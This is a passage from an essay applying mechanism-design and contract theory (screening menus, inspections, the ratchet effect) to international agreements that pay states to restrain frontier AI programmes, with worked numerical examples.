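The closest case between actual states is sulphur pollution. In *Optimal incentives to reduce transboundary emissions*, Huber and Wirl (1996) studied how Austria might pay the former Czechoslovakia to emit less. Austria did not know how much damage Czechoslovakia thought the pollution was doing within its own borders. According to Kerschbamer and Maderner, the main danger in this model was that a polluter that cared about the environment would claim not to, hoping for more compensation. Huber and Wirl therefore proposed paying polluters more the more they cared, and paying nothing to those that cared too little.

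Kerschbamer and Maderner (2001), in *Optimal Control of Upstream Pollution under Asymmetric Information*, changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. In their model, the downstream country on a river makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the polluting country upstream, which exaggerates its concern for the environment.

Kerschbamer and Maderner changed the starting point to an equilibrium in which each country has already chosen the emissions that suit it best, given what the other emits. Huber and Wirl had implicitly assumed that the pollution before the offer did not reflect what the polluter's government wanted. This was reasonable for Czechoslovakia, where the pollution was largely a legacy of decades of socialist planning.

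As a made-up example, suppose that under central planning, a country would emit the same amount whether or not its new government cared about pollution. Cutting one more tonne would cost 6 in lost output. A caring government would value the cleaner air at 5 and an indifferent one at 1, so the net cost of the cut would be 1 for the caring government and 5 for the indifferent one. The caring government is the lower-cost supplier, and it earns a rent by posing as indifferent.

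Now each type of government chooses its own emissions before the offer arrives. It cuts emissions until cutting one more tonne would lose as much output as the cleaner water is worth at home. The caring government stops when both equal 5, and the indifferent one when both equal 1. From there, a slight further cut would leave either type almost no worse off.

After a full tonne of cuts, the caring government's cost in output has risen to 6 and its benefit at home has fallen to 4, so further cuts cost it a net 2 per tonne. The indifferent government's cost has risen to 2 and its benefit has fallen only to 0.8, a net cost of 1.2. Because the indifferent government now has the lower net cost, it can profit by claiming that it cares deeply, has already cleaned up, and would find any further cut costly.

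The polluter in this model also has a reason to understate its concern about the pollution, because a government that seems content with things as they are appears to need a larger payment to sign. Kerschbamer and Maderner prove that the incentive to exaggerate concern is always stronger in their model. The least caring type makes its efficient cut, and every other type cuts less than would be efficient. The downstream country may even do best to offer terms that the most caring polluters reject. Under Huber and Wirl's scheme, by contrast, the least caring polluters got nothing.

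Both versions need a reason why the victim can't infer the polluter's concern from its emissions. In the river model, the downstream country can measure the total pollution in the water but not how much the upstream country adds, because some comes from natural sources and old contaminated sites. A high reading could mean that the upstream country cares little about pollution or that the background level is high. An outsider that can count a state's chips but cannot see how they are used has much the same problem.

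Fear of what advanced AI might do is the counterpart of concern for the environment. A worried government may already have stopped the projects that seemed least worth the risk, leaving only those it values highly. An unworried government would then want to sound worried and claim that it has already held back as much as it can. But if private companies built the country's AI programme with little direction from the state, the programme's size does not reflect what the leaders want. A worried government would then value restraint for its own sake, so it would want to hide its fear and be paid for something it partly wants to do anyway.

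The direction in which a state lies could also change while its programme stays the same. One of Kerschbamer and Maderner's referees pointed out that Huber and Wirl's approach still applies if the polluter's concern shifts randomly, so that past emissions no longer reveal anything about it. An election or a serious AI accident might shift a government's concern in this way. The offering side would then need to know whether the programme reflects the current government's priorities before it could tell which package to make less attractive. Kerschbamer and Maderner derived their prediction of how governments would misreport from theory alone.

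### When the most expensive restraint is worth the most

Non-responsiveness considerably reduces the offering side's expected gain in the running example. When each unit of a capable state's restraint is worth 6 more than a unit of a weak state's, the offering side expects to gain 40.5 from the single package of 9 units for 36. With full information, it would buy 12 units from the capable state for 48 and 8 units from the weak state for 16, and would expect to gain 52.

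The buyer loses 11.5, of which 9 is rent paid to weak states. It loses the other 2.5 because it buys 9 units from every state, when it would rather buy 12 from each capable state and 8 from each weak one. A bonus for extra units would not help, because any bonus large enough to persuade a capable state would be more than enough to persuade a weak one.

*A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems* (Guesnerie and Laffont, 1984) showed that a similar limit applies to a continuous range of types under fairly weak assumptions. It also describes a case where no mechanism can extract information that the buyer could use. In the restraint example, the buyer signs a deal with every state and never learns which type each state is.

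The problem disappears if the states whose contribution matters most can also make it at the lowest cost. Suppose the offering side buys conversion, and a unit from a capable state is again worth 6 more than one from a weak state. The best menu then lets each state choose between converting 14 units for a payment of 36 and converting 4 units for 16. The capable state takes the larger package. The expected gain is 53, compared with 58 under full information, so hidden information reduces the gain by 5 instead of 11.5.

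Conversion has that advantage, but it can substitute for restraint only if the converted chips would otherwise have trained frontier models. A state could convert one cluster and build another. The side making the offer may therefore have to pay for restraint directly and look for other terms that affect the types of state differently, such as inspections.

### When refusing depends on what others do

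In Kerschbamer and Maderner's model, river pollution flows only downstream, so the paying country can offer only money. In a race to build AI, each side's programme affects the other. The offering side can therefore offer its own restraint as well as money, and what a state gets by refusing depends on how the offering side would respond.

*The principal–agent model with multilateral externalities* (Helm and Wirl, 2014) analyses a climate treaty in which one country offers another a contract without knowing how much the other is willing to pay for lower emissions. Because each country's emissions harm the other, the offering country uses both subsidies and cuts in its own emissions to persuade the other to join.

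In some of the resulting contracts, the subsidy stays constant or even falls as the partner cuts more. It can also turn negative, so that the partner reduces its emissions and pays the offering country. If the partner turns out to care little about the climate, the offering country may emit more than it would without a contract. If the partner cares a great deal, the offering country can end up worse off than with no deal. It may still want to offer such a menu because it has to choose the terms before it knows which type of partner it has.

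An AI coalition could similarly promise to slow its own programme. Governments that feared the coalition's AI would value that promise most, and some might restrain themselves without being paid. The timing could matter too. *Climate Policies with Private Information* (Helm and Wirl, 2016) finds that a country that commits to cutting its own emissions before negotiations always lowers total emissions, contrary to an influential earlier result by Michael Hoel. This gives some support for slowing down before an AI deal, although emissions add up across countries in a way that AI capabilities may not.

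Martimort and Sand-Zantman also trace possible inefficiencies in climate agreements to what countries expect to happen if talks fail. If the side making the offer had enough influence over those expectations, it could lower other states' reservation values.

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) applies this idea to an extreme case, Ukraine, which had inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. One estimate put the cost of keeping the arsenal working at more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the weapons, but they feared that Ukraine might sell them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, $350 million for dismantling weapons and a further $200 million from President Clinton.

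In one model, a seller owns a single object that could harm everyone who does not get it. A potential buyer can stay out of the sale, but it can still be harmed if someone else buys the object. The seller can therefore threaten to sell to the rival a buyer fears most if that buyer stays out. This threat determines the buyer's reservation value, so the seller can charge the buyer almost as much as the worst harm it fears. If every possible sale would harm the others by more than the object is worth to its new owner, the seller does best to keep the object and collect payment from every potential buyer.

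This strategy still works, though less well, when buyers have private information. Jehiel and colleagues give an example with two buyers, each of whom privately knows what the object is worth to it and how much harm it would do to the other by owning it. Each of these four numbers is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller does best by selling only if the higher of the two values exceeds 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a harmless object. More than half the time it sells nothing, yet each buyer always pays at least 3/8. The seller expects to collect about 1.11, compared with about 0.42 for a harmless object.

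The roles are reversed here, since the party with the dangerous object designs the offer. A state with a frontier programme might do the same and ask everyone who fears it to pay. One result holds whichever side designs the deal. A buyer's willingness to pay depends on what the object is worth to it, not on the harm it would do to others, so the seller cannot usefully distinguish more harmful buyers from less harmful ones. It has to rely on the average harm, and it sometimes sells when everyone would be better off if it didn't. Similarly, a menu for AI restraint can reveal what restraint costs a state, but it reveals how dangerous the state's programme is to others only if danger and cost are correlated.

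The seller's profit also depends on threats that it might not want to carry out. Jehiel and colleagues assume it can commit to them, and expect worse outcomes if it can't. Commitment would be a serious problem for a coalition that threatened to give advanced AI to the rivals of any state that refused its offer. Carrying out the threat would spread the technology the coalition was paying to restrain, so a state that refused might reasonably expect the coalition to back down.

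## What can inspection terms do that payment terms cannot?

When a deal requires a complete halt, the offering side cannot use payments alone to distinguish between types of state. Every state that signs ends up with a payment and no frontier programme, so its type affects only what it would have had by refusing. The offering side would prefer to pay each state the least it would accept, and it might hope to learn each state's type through long negotiations.

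### Why longer negotiations do not help

Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, proved that this hope fails in a closely related case. In their model, two countries divide a prize and go to war if they can't agree. One of them privately knows how well it would do in a war.

The proof relies on the ability of one type of the informed country to mimic another. If two types both settled under some negotiating procedure and one got better terms, the other could get those terms by making the same statements, offers and refusals. It would do so because a share of the prize is worth the same to both types. All types that settle must therefore receive the same terms, and any type that expects more from war than from those terms will fight. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer produces the same pattern, so for any negotiating procedure, some ultimatum would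 lead to the same settlement and the same risk of war.

This equivalence holds for games in which the countries don't randomise and chance plays no part after the game starts. It also requires that bargaining tactics leave the payoffs from war unchanged, which rules out surprise attacks. If talks can break down by accident, a strong country could hold out for better terms at a greater risk of war, and different types could then settle on different terms. But the side that writes the rules can still do at least as well with a well-chosen ultimatum.

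Fey and Kenkel also examined 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007 and found no significant link between ultimatums and war. This fits their theory, in which countries choose among procedures that lead to the same result, but finding no significant link is fairly weak support for it.

In ordinary trade, unlike in a crisis, a buyer's type changes what the agreement itself is worth, so a seller can lower the price over time and buyers who want the product less will wait. Partial restraint resembles trade. A unit of restraint costs a capable state 4 and a weak state 2, so a menu of 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16 can lead the weak state to choose the larger package and the capable state the smaller one. A complete halt is closer to the crisis model, because there is no smaller package for a capable state to choose.

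Climate agreements can also end up with identical terms for everyone, for a different reason. *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* (2021) restates a result by Harrison and Lagunoff about an international organisation that sets emissions quotas. Each country privately knows how much weight it puts on its own emissions relative to conserving the climate. With full information, countries that put more weight on emissions would get larger quotas. But under the model's conditions, even the greenest country would like to emit more than the largest of these quotas allows, so every country would claim to need the largest one. If the organisation doesn't investigate, its best option is to give every country the same quota.

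Suppose ten countries share a carbon stock of 100, and the weights they put on emissions range from 0.4 to 0.6 with an average of 0.5. With full information, their quotas would run from 4 to 6. Without investigation, everyone gets 5 if staying outside the agreement carries a heavy penalty. If staying outside carries no penalty, the quota needed to keep everyone in rises to about 9.4, which is what the least climate-minded country would emit anyway.

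The model has no payments between countries, so the organisation can't reward a country for accepting a tighter quota. The result therefore doesn't count against menus that combine restraint with money, but it is more worrying for an AI agreement whose only benefit is membership.

### Inspecting claims

Inspections let the offering side base a payment on a state's actual characteristics as well as on the package it picks. Economists have studied this mainly as a problem of auditing. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied a contract between two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other can observe only through a costly audit. If the contract must fix in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best one resembles a loan in which the lender audits the borrower only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay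 in full.

*Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) applies the idea to a regulated firm. The regulator audits the firm when it reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if the costs turn out lower than the report implied. In both models, the auditor does not audit claims that nobody would gain by faking.

In the running example, a state's claim to be capable is the one worth checking. Suppose the offering side returns to its full-information packages, which are 8 units of restraint for a payment of 16 or 6 units for 24. Without inspection, a weak state would take the second package and gain 12. Now suppose inspectors examine half of the states that choose the second package, after those states have supplied their restraint, and can always tell a weak state from a capable one. The offering side pays the capable states and withholds payment from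 any weak state the inspectors find.

A weak state that poses as capable is certain to bear 12 in restraint costs, and it collects the 24 only half the time:

½ × 24 − 12 = 0

A state that takes the other type's package does no better than with its own, so the rent disappears. Half of all states are capable and inspectors visit half of those, so the offering side pays for an inspection a quarter of the time. If an inspection costs c, the expected gain is 25 − c/4, compared with 20 from the best menu without inspection. Inspection is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 20, a generous limit given that the capable state's whole payment is 24.

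Inspecting every claim would cost twice as much without deterring any more of the lies that matter, so it would beat the plain menu only if an inspection cost less than 10. Townsend also found that random audits can do better than fixed ones.

### When to inspect, and what to do to a state that lied

The calculation depends on the false claimant having already paid for its restraint. If inspectors come before restraint begins, a weak state that they catch has lost nothing. It gains 12 when they don't come and zero when they do, an average of 6, so lying is worth a try. To deter it, the offering side would have to add a penalty of 12 for a false claim:

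½ × 12 − ½ × 12 = 0

A deposit could serve as the penalty. Each state that claimed to be capable would put down 12 and lose it only if inspectors found the claim false. The offering side could instead inspect every claim in advance, which needs no penalty but doubles the number of inspections.

Late inspection avoids the penalty, but once a state has supplied its restraint, the offering side can save 24 by declaring that the state failed its inspection. A state that foresaw this might refuse to sign unless a neutral party did the inspecting.

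Heavier penalties allow fewer inspections. If a state caught after supplying restraint loses the payment and also pays a penalty P, inspectors need to examine a share 12/(24 + P) of claims. A penalty of 24 reduces that share from a half to a quarter, and a penalty of 96 reduces it to a tenth.

*Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* finds the same trade-off among many countries. In its model, investigators with a limited budget verify each country's claim with some probability. The organisation expels any country it catches exaggerating its difficulties, and that country suffers a loss from being outside. If the loss is large enough, the organisation can assign every country its full-information quota, however small the budget. Without investigators, the same loss can persuade countries to join but can't make them honest, because the organisation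 never expels a member for lying.

In the climate model, everyone can see emissions perfectly, and investigators look only into what cutting them would cost. For AI, the same inspectors might have to check both what a state could do and what it is doing. According to the note, an organisation may also be reluctant to investigate the powerful countries whose approval it wants. In an AI agreement, these would probably be the capable states.

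Sovereign states can refuse to pay a large fine, so the offering side may prefer to reward honesty. Suppose it inspects only one in five of the states that claim to be capable. It pays 15 to a state it doesn't inspect, 60 to one it inspects and confirms, and nothing to one it catches. A capable state receives 24 on average, which covers its costs, while a weak state posing as capable receives 12 on average and spends all of it on restraint. Capable states would want to be inspected. But four times out of five, a capable state would not be inspected and would end up 9 short of its costs, and its government might leave the deal before supplying everything it promised.

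### Inspections that make mistakes

Real inspectors would sometimes get a state's type wrong. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) models verification as a choice among tests that each type passes with some probability. A test's usefulness depends on how much more likely the honest type is to pass it than the types that might imitate it.

Suppose a capable state passes an inspection 80% of the time and a weak state passes 40% of the time. The test is poor, but the offering side can still inspect every state that claims to be capable, paying 30 for 6 units if it passes and nothing if it fails. A capable state then receives 24 on average and a weak state that lies receives 12, so the weak state again gains nothing by lying. The rent disappears because the capable state is twice as likely to pass and costs twice as much to restrain. A risk-averse capable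 state would want more than 24 on average, though, because it would have a one in five chance of going unpaid despite being honest.

A less accurate test removes only part of the rent. If a capable state always passes and a weak state passes three times out of four, the offering side should ask the capable state for 5 units instead of 4 or 6. The weak state keeps a rent of 5, and the expected gain before the cost of inspecting is 22.25. Ball and Kattwinkel find a similar progression in their general model. As tests improve, the best scheme moves gradually from the ordinary menu to one that leaves no rent.

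Deciding what to inspect is harder. Baron and Besanko's auditor can observe the firm's realised costs, but a state's main cost is the advantage it gives up, which inspectors cannot observe directly. They could count the state's chips and test its models. This would remove the rent that comes from hidden capability, but not any rent that comes from hidden priorities.

### Will the inspections take place?

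If the threat of inspection works, every state that claims to be capable is telling the truth, so each inspection costs money and uncovers no lies. The offering side will be tempted to skip it. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes this problem and adds that outsiders find it extremely difficult to check whether someone is keeping a promise to audit at random. Weak states that expected the offering side to skip inspections would go back to lying.

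Suppose that an inspection costs 6 and that the offering side decides whether to inspect only after the state has supplied restraint. Catching a false claim saves the offering side 24, so inspecting is worth the cost only if at least a quarter of the claims are false. In equilibrium, a third of weak states lie and the offering side inspects half the claims. A quarter of the claims are then false, so an inspection saves on average exactly what it costs, and the inspection rate leaves a weak state equally well off whether it lies or tells the truth.

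The table compares the schemes when an inspection costs 6, assuming inspectors make no mistakes.

| Scheme | Share of claims inspected | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best menu without inspection | none | 20 |
| Every claim, before restraint begins | all | 22 |
| Random, after restraint, with no binding promise to inspect | half | 22.7 |
| Random, after restraint, with a binding promise | half | 23.5 |
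| Random, with a bonus for confirmed states | one in five | 24.4 |

A binding promise adds only 0.8 here, so an offering side that couldn't make one would still benefit from inspectors. But it would have to tolerate some lying and publicly withhold payment from governments it caught, which may be harder for diplomats than for tax authorities.

### Finding out before making an offer

A state could also let inspectors in before negotiations start. Climate treaties often follow a first agreement that sets no targets but creates a body to collect information. Slechten (2015), in *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information*, asks when countries would let such a body certify their costs. In the model, two countries negotiate over how much pollution each will cut and what one will pay the other. Neither knows the other's costs, but either can have its own certified before they negotiate.

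Whether countries agree to certification, and whether they reach an efficient deal, depends on how uncertain the costs are. Suppose both countries benefit equally from cleaner air. If the highest possible cost is no more than twice the lowest, they can reach an efficient deal without certification. If it is between two and three times the lowest, one country agrees to certification, and that is enough for an efficient deal. Between three and five times, only one agrees, and the efficient deal sometimes fails. Above five times, both agree and the efficient deal succeeds again.

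In the middle range of uncertainty, each country wants to free-ride by letting the other certify first, because a certified country can no longer exaggerate its costs and so loses its information rent. When uncertainty is very large, one certificate is so unlikely to save the deal that neither country wants to risk getting one.

Slechten assumes that countries decide about certification before they know their own costs, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. A government deciding whether to open its AI programme to inspection would already know a good deal about the programme, so others could learn something from its decision. In the running example, a capable state has a reason to seek certification because it needs the higher payment, so a state that declined would look weak. This inference fails if capable states also decline for fear of what inspectors would see.

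Another way to learn about a state is to help it. Members of the nuclear non-proliferation regime give technical assistance to countries that might want nuclear weapons, even though it could help those countries build them. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* suggests that they do so because working with a country's scientists reveals how proficient those scientists are, which helps donors judge what other concessions the country needs. In the paper's model, this information is sometimes worth the bargaining power that donors lose by speeding up the programme.

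Assistance can also lead to proliferation if donors correctly believe that a country is competent but then see misleading signs of incompetence. The same could happen with AI. In the running example, when the offering side puts the probability that a state is weak at 3/4 or more, it does best to drop the capable state's package altogether. A capable state whose engineers had performed badly, by accident or on purpose, would then receive an offer it would refuse, and it would keep whatever chips and training had come with the assistance.

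### Capability is easier to hide than to fake

The ordinary theory of menus assumes that a party can send any message, whatever its true type. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) instead let the available messages depend on the party's true type, and worked out when the revelation principle still holds.

A state can prove that it has a frontier AI model by demonstrating it, but it can't prove that it lacks one, because a capable state can always perform badly. Ball and Kattwinkel capture this asymmetry by assuming that every type can fail any test on purpose. They cite Roger Myerson's example that a good pianist can play poorly on purpose, but a bad one can't play well. A payer can therefore reserve a prize for states that pass a test, but not for states that are unable to pass.

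The asymmetry favours the offering side in payments for restraint, because the state it worries about is a weak one posing as capable. If only a capable state can pass the demonstration, the offering side can restrict the package of 6 units for 24 to states that pass it. Weak states then have to take 8 units for 16, and the offering side gets its full-information gain of 25, less the cost of the demonstration, without needing penalties or random visits.

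The same test is useless when the offering side pays for conversion to civilian use, because the capable state then wants to look weak and can fail on purpose.

Even when the payment is for restraint, a demonstration of capability must test something that a weak state can't borrow. Otherwise, a government could rent foreign computing power or present a lightly modified version of someone else's released model. Training a new model on the state's own chips while inspectors watched would be more convincing, but it would involve some of the activity that the offering side wants to stop. Paying more for proven capability also gives weak states a reason to acquire it.

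States may also hide some of their AI projects. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study an agent who can conceal some of its technologies but can't pretend to have ones it lacks. The agent will disclose everything only if its payoff never falls when it reveals more. Where the designer would prefer to give more capable agents a lower payoff, the best it can do is give a range of them the same payoff. A coalition buying the closure of AI projects would face a similar constraint. If admitting to a second data centre meant tougher terms and no extra benefit for a state, the state would admit to only one.

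### What inspectors might take home

So far, we have assumed that inspections cost the offering side money and do the inspected state no harm. In practice, they can harm the inspected state, because inspectors also learn things that have little to do with the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

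In their model, one state may arm in secret while another tries to detect it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or to win an arms race. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no deal is possible. If monitoring had no military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

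Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996 Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to Iraq's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspectors. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

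Inspection can be a term in the menu in its own right because it burdens some states more than others. A capable state plausibly has more to lose from it, including its training methods, its models and any military uses of them. This is a problem for an offering side that wants to pair high pay with heavy inspection.

Under the best menu in the running example, a state receives 24 for 8 units or 16 for 4 units. Suppose the smaller package now comes with inspectors who check only that the state is keeping its promises, and their visit costs a capable state 6 in lost secrets and a weak state 1. The payment for the 4 units then has to rise to 22 to keep the capable state willing. A weak state that takes this package now nets 22 − 8 − 1 = 13 instead of 8, so the change makes the package more attractive to the type the offering side wanted to deter.

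If the burdens were reversed, 1 for the capable state and 6 for the weak one, the payment would rise only to 17, and a weak state would net 3 by posing as capable. The burdens could be reversed in practice because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, the danger of an inspection depends on which other secrets lie near the thing being inspected. A country where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press reports on public affairs has less to hide than one where the military runs the sites. A weak but secretive government might therefore fear inspectors more than a capable and open one.

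States can resist inspection to hide weakness. Britain did so between the wars because inspections would have exposed the deficiencies of its armed forces, and Saddam Hussein told American interrogators after his capture that he had feared looking weak to Iran. A state that deters its neighbours by appearing to have a strong AI programme might accept much less money to avoid inspection.

If its inspectors could recognise capability as well as check compliance, the offering side would not have to guess which type minds inspection more. It could pay the extra 6 only to states the inspectors confirm as capable, so a weak state would bear its share of the burden without receiving the compensation.

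The burden is more useful in the conversion example, where capable states want to pose as weak. The offering side can attach the inspection to the package meant for weak states, which have few secrets, and pay them 1 more for accepting it. A capable state that took this package would now net 3 instead of 8. The inspectors don't have to find anything out for this to work, and the expected gain rises from 20 to 22, less the cost of the inspectors.

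### What AI inspectors could establish

As of 2025, inspectors could have verified some kinds of AI agreement, but not the kind that a menu for restraint needs most. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms improve rapidly and that large models are trained across many small data centres. It compares what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

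| Agreement | Verifiable immediately | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips | yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | the same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | yes | yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | no | maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | no | yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

The fourth row covers most of what restraint would mean in practice, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Satellites and spies can't reliably check such a limit, so Harack and colleagues propose schemes that rely on cooperation. One would require simple, narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that could run the necessary checks without exposing secrets. They think this could work within a few years, but the equipment would have to be built and installed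 first.

For screening, inspectors would have the different and partly easier job of establishing how capable a state is when it chooses its package. They could start by counting chips. Inspectors inside Huawei's Horinger campus, for example, could presumably narrow the wide range of the satellite-based estimate a great deal. A supervised demonstration could then show what the state's engineers can do with those chips. Neither step would rule out another site or reveal how much the state's leaders valued the programme.

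Verification that protects secrets would make inspections less dangerous for the inspected state, so a capable state would want less extra payment to accept them. But a system that confirms only that no forbidden training run has taken place would produce the same result for a capable state holding back and a weak state that could never have attempted one. The offering side would need a separate test of capability before agreeing to the extra payment.

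## Why does honesty cost a state when deals are renewed?

When a state chooses a package or passes an inspection, the offering side learns something about its type and will still know it when the deal expires. Payments for AI restraint would probably come up for renewal, because nobody can write sensible terms for AI a decade ahead. A state that expects a second deal therefore has to consider how its choice today will affect the next offer.

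### From Soviet factories to contract theory

When a Soviet factory met or beat its output target, planners raised the target for later years. Managers who expected this had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2013) describes it as among the first problems identified in modern incentive theory. It also occurs in private firms. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

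Early models assumed that the planner announced in advance how it would revise its targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) dropped this assumption because real planners rarely bound themselves this way. A planner's successor might ignore the promise, and a detailed plan for many firms over many years would take a lot of work to write.

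In the model, a planner pays a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output, and sets new terms after seeing how much the firm produced. A productive firm can hide its productivity by producing only as much as an unproductive one would. It loses some bonus now but gets easier terms later. The productive firm produces at full capacity and reveals itself if the future counts for little, hides if the future counts for a lot, and does each some of the time in between.

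The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first bonus. Its best option may even be to set first-period terms that unproductive firms reject, although it would have included those firms in a single-period deal. A productive firm could then hide only by producing nothing.

### The running example over two periods

The weak state corresponds to the productive firm, because it gives up less for each unit of restraint. Suppose the offering side buys restraint for two periods of equal length, each state's type stays the same, and the offering side can commit only to the current period's terms. It starts with its best one-period menu, which offers a payment of 24 for 8 units of restraint, or 16 for 4 units.

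If each state picks the package meant for it, the offering side knows each state's type when the second period begins. It then makes its full-information offers, which are 16 for 8 units of restraint to the weak state and 24 for 6 units to the capable one. The weak state gains nothing from its offer, because the 16 only covers its cost. If it had passed as capable, it would have received 24 for restraint that costs it 12, a gain of 12.

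The weak state therefore wants 12 more than before to be honest in the first period, so its payment has to rise from 24 to 36. But a capable state can now take the 36, supply 8 units at a cost of 32, and keep 4. In the second period, the offering side mistakes it for a weak state and offers 16 for another 8 units. The capable state refuses and leaves. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) call this strategy "take-the-money-and-run" in *Turning the Ratchet*.

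If the second period counts for less than the first, the problem is smaller. Let δ (delta) be its weight relative to the first period. The weak state's payment must then be 24 + 12δ, and a capable state that takes it gains

24 + 12δ − 32 = 12δ − 8

This is positive once δ exceeds 2/3. The offering side can then keep the types apart only by widening the gap between the two packages. With equally weighted periods, the gap must be at least 6 units, and the cheapest such menu offers 9 units for 36 or 3 units for 12. A capable state would then only break even by taking the larger package.

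Alternatively, the offering side could offer everyone 6 units for 24 in the first period, learning nothing about them, and save the menu for the second. The table compares the offering side's expected total gain under each plan with what it would get if it could promise to repeat the best menu.

| Plan | Periods of equal length | Second period twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Best menu in both periods, with a binding promise | 40 | 60 |
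| One package for all, then the best menu | 38 | 58 |
| Full separation at the start | 38.5 | 50 |

When the second period is twice as long, separation requires a package of 12 units for 48 and nothing for the capable state. The offering side gains nothing in the first period, and what it learns isn't worth the price.

The offering side is worse off when it is free to change the terms. Over two equal periods, a weak state nets 16 if the offering side binds itself to the menu, 18 under full separation and 20 if everyone first gets the same package. The capable state breaks even in all three cases, but it supplies 10 units of restraint in total with the single package first and 8 under the binding promise. If the capable state's restraint matters most, as it probably does for AI, the single package may be a smaller sacrifice than it appears from the totals.

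### Why more types make separation impossible

If there are only two types of state, the offering side can separate them by paying enough. Laffont and Tirole showed that when types vary continuously, no first-period offer can separate all of them. Their model concerns a regulator and a firm that privately knows its own efficiency, but the argument also applies to restraint.

If the first-period menu is the continuous one described earlier, each state's choice reveals its exact cost. A state whose cost is 3 per unit could then gain by choosing the package meant for a state with a cost of 3.01. It would lose about 0.0001 in the first period, because neighbouring packages are almost equally good for it. In the second period, the offering side would pay it 3.01 per unit for about 7 units, a gain of 0.07.

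The offering side also cannot solve this by paying more for honesty. A reward large enough to keep the state with a cost of 3 honest would also attract the state with a cost of 3.01, which could take the money and then refuse the next offer. The two states would have opposite reasons to lie, and any payment that removed one reason would leave the other.

Even with only a few types, separation can require a state to supply far more units than the offering side values. Suppose there are five types, with costs of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 per unit, and two equally weighted periods. For each pair of neighbouring types, the lower-cost state must supply more in the first period than the higher-cost state, by at least the amount the offering side would buy from the higher-cost state in the second. These minimum gaps are 7.5, 7, 6.5 and 6 units, so the lowest-cost state would have to supply at least 27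 units, although the offering side places no value on units beyond 10.

Laffont and Tirole also found that when the types are close together, the regulator can do no better than treat nearly all of them alike, except by using very complicated schemes that still treat many types alike. This holds even when a single-period menu would separate every type. Under some conditions the regulator can still sort types into a few broad groups, but the options offered to different groups must be far apart. For AI restraint, this would favour two or three very different packages over a finely graded tariff.

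### What happens in a long relationship

A two-period model might understate the problem, since a state that successfully hides its type can keep benefiting at every renewal. In *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, Gerardi and Maestri (2020) studied a firm and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. The worker knows their own productivity but the firm does not, and the firm can commit only to short-term contracts.

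When both sides are very patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers both types the same contract forever and never learns which type the worker is. If the worker is instead likely to be productive, the firm gets rid of the unproductive type at the very beginning.

The second outcome is alarming for AI, because the "unproductive" type corresponds to the capable state, for which restraint is expensive. In the running example, the offering side gains 18 per period from one package for both types. If it deals only with weak states, it gains 32 when the state is weak. If these are its only choices, it should drop the capable state once the probability of facing a weak one exceeds 18/32, or about 56%. In a single-period deal with a menu, the threshold was 75%. A coalition that could promise nothing beyond the current deal might therefore give up on capable states sooner,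 unless it valued their restraint more highly.

### Do people really hold back?

The theory assumes that people look ahead and conceal their abilities, and laboratory tests support this in part. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, had Chinese students and managers play the parts of firms and planners. Many of the managers faced the same situation in their real jobs. Players with productive firms learned to hide their productivity, but only gradually, and some never did. Raising the stakes fivefold produced more strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, instead of abstractly, made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students.

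*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) reports that an earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri found little evidence of a ratchet effect. Most players in the worker's role revealed their type. But the players setting the quotas seldom raised them for those who did, so hiding it would have gained the workers little.

In their own experiment, Cardella and Depew paid 229 people at Texas Tech University to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes over two ten-minute periods. A baseline group earned 20 cents per envelope in both periods and completed an average of 34.6 in the first. Another group heard in advance that anyone who completed more than 29 in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. Under that rule, even the fastest baseline worker, who completed 54, would have earned more by stopping at 29.

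The workers held back significantly when the pay cut depended on their individual output. When it depended on how many members of a group of seven exceeded the limit, they mostly worked at full speed, since each could leave the holding back to the others. After three minutes of private discussion, groups began to hold back again. Holding back also made people slower later, because they had practised less.

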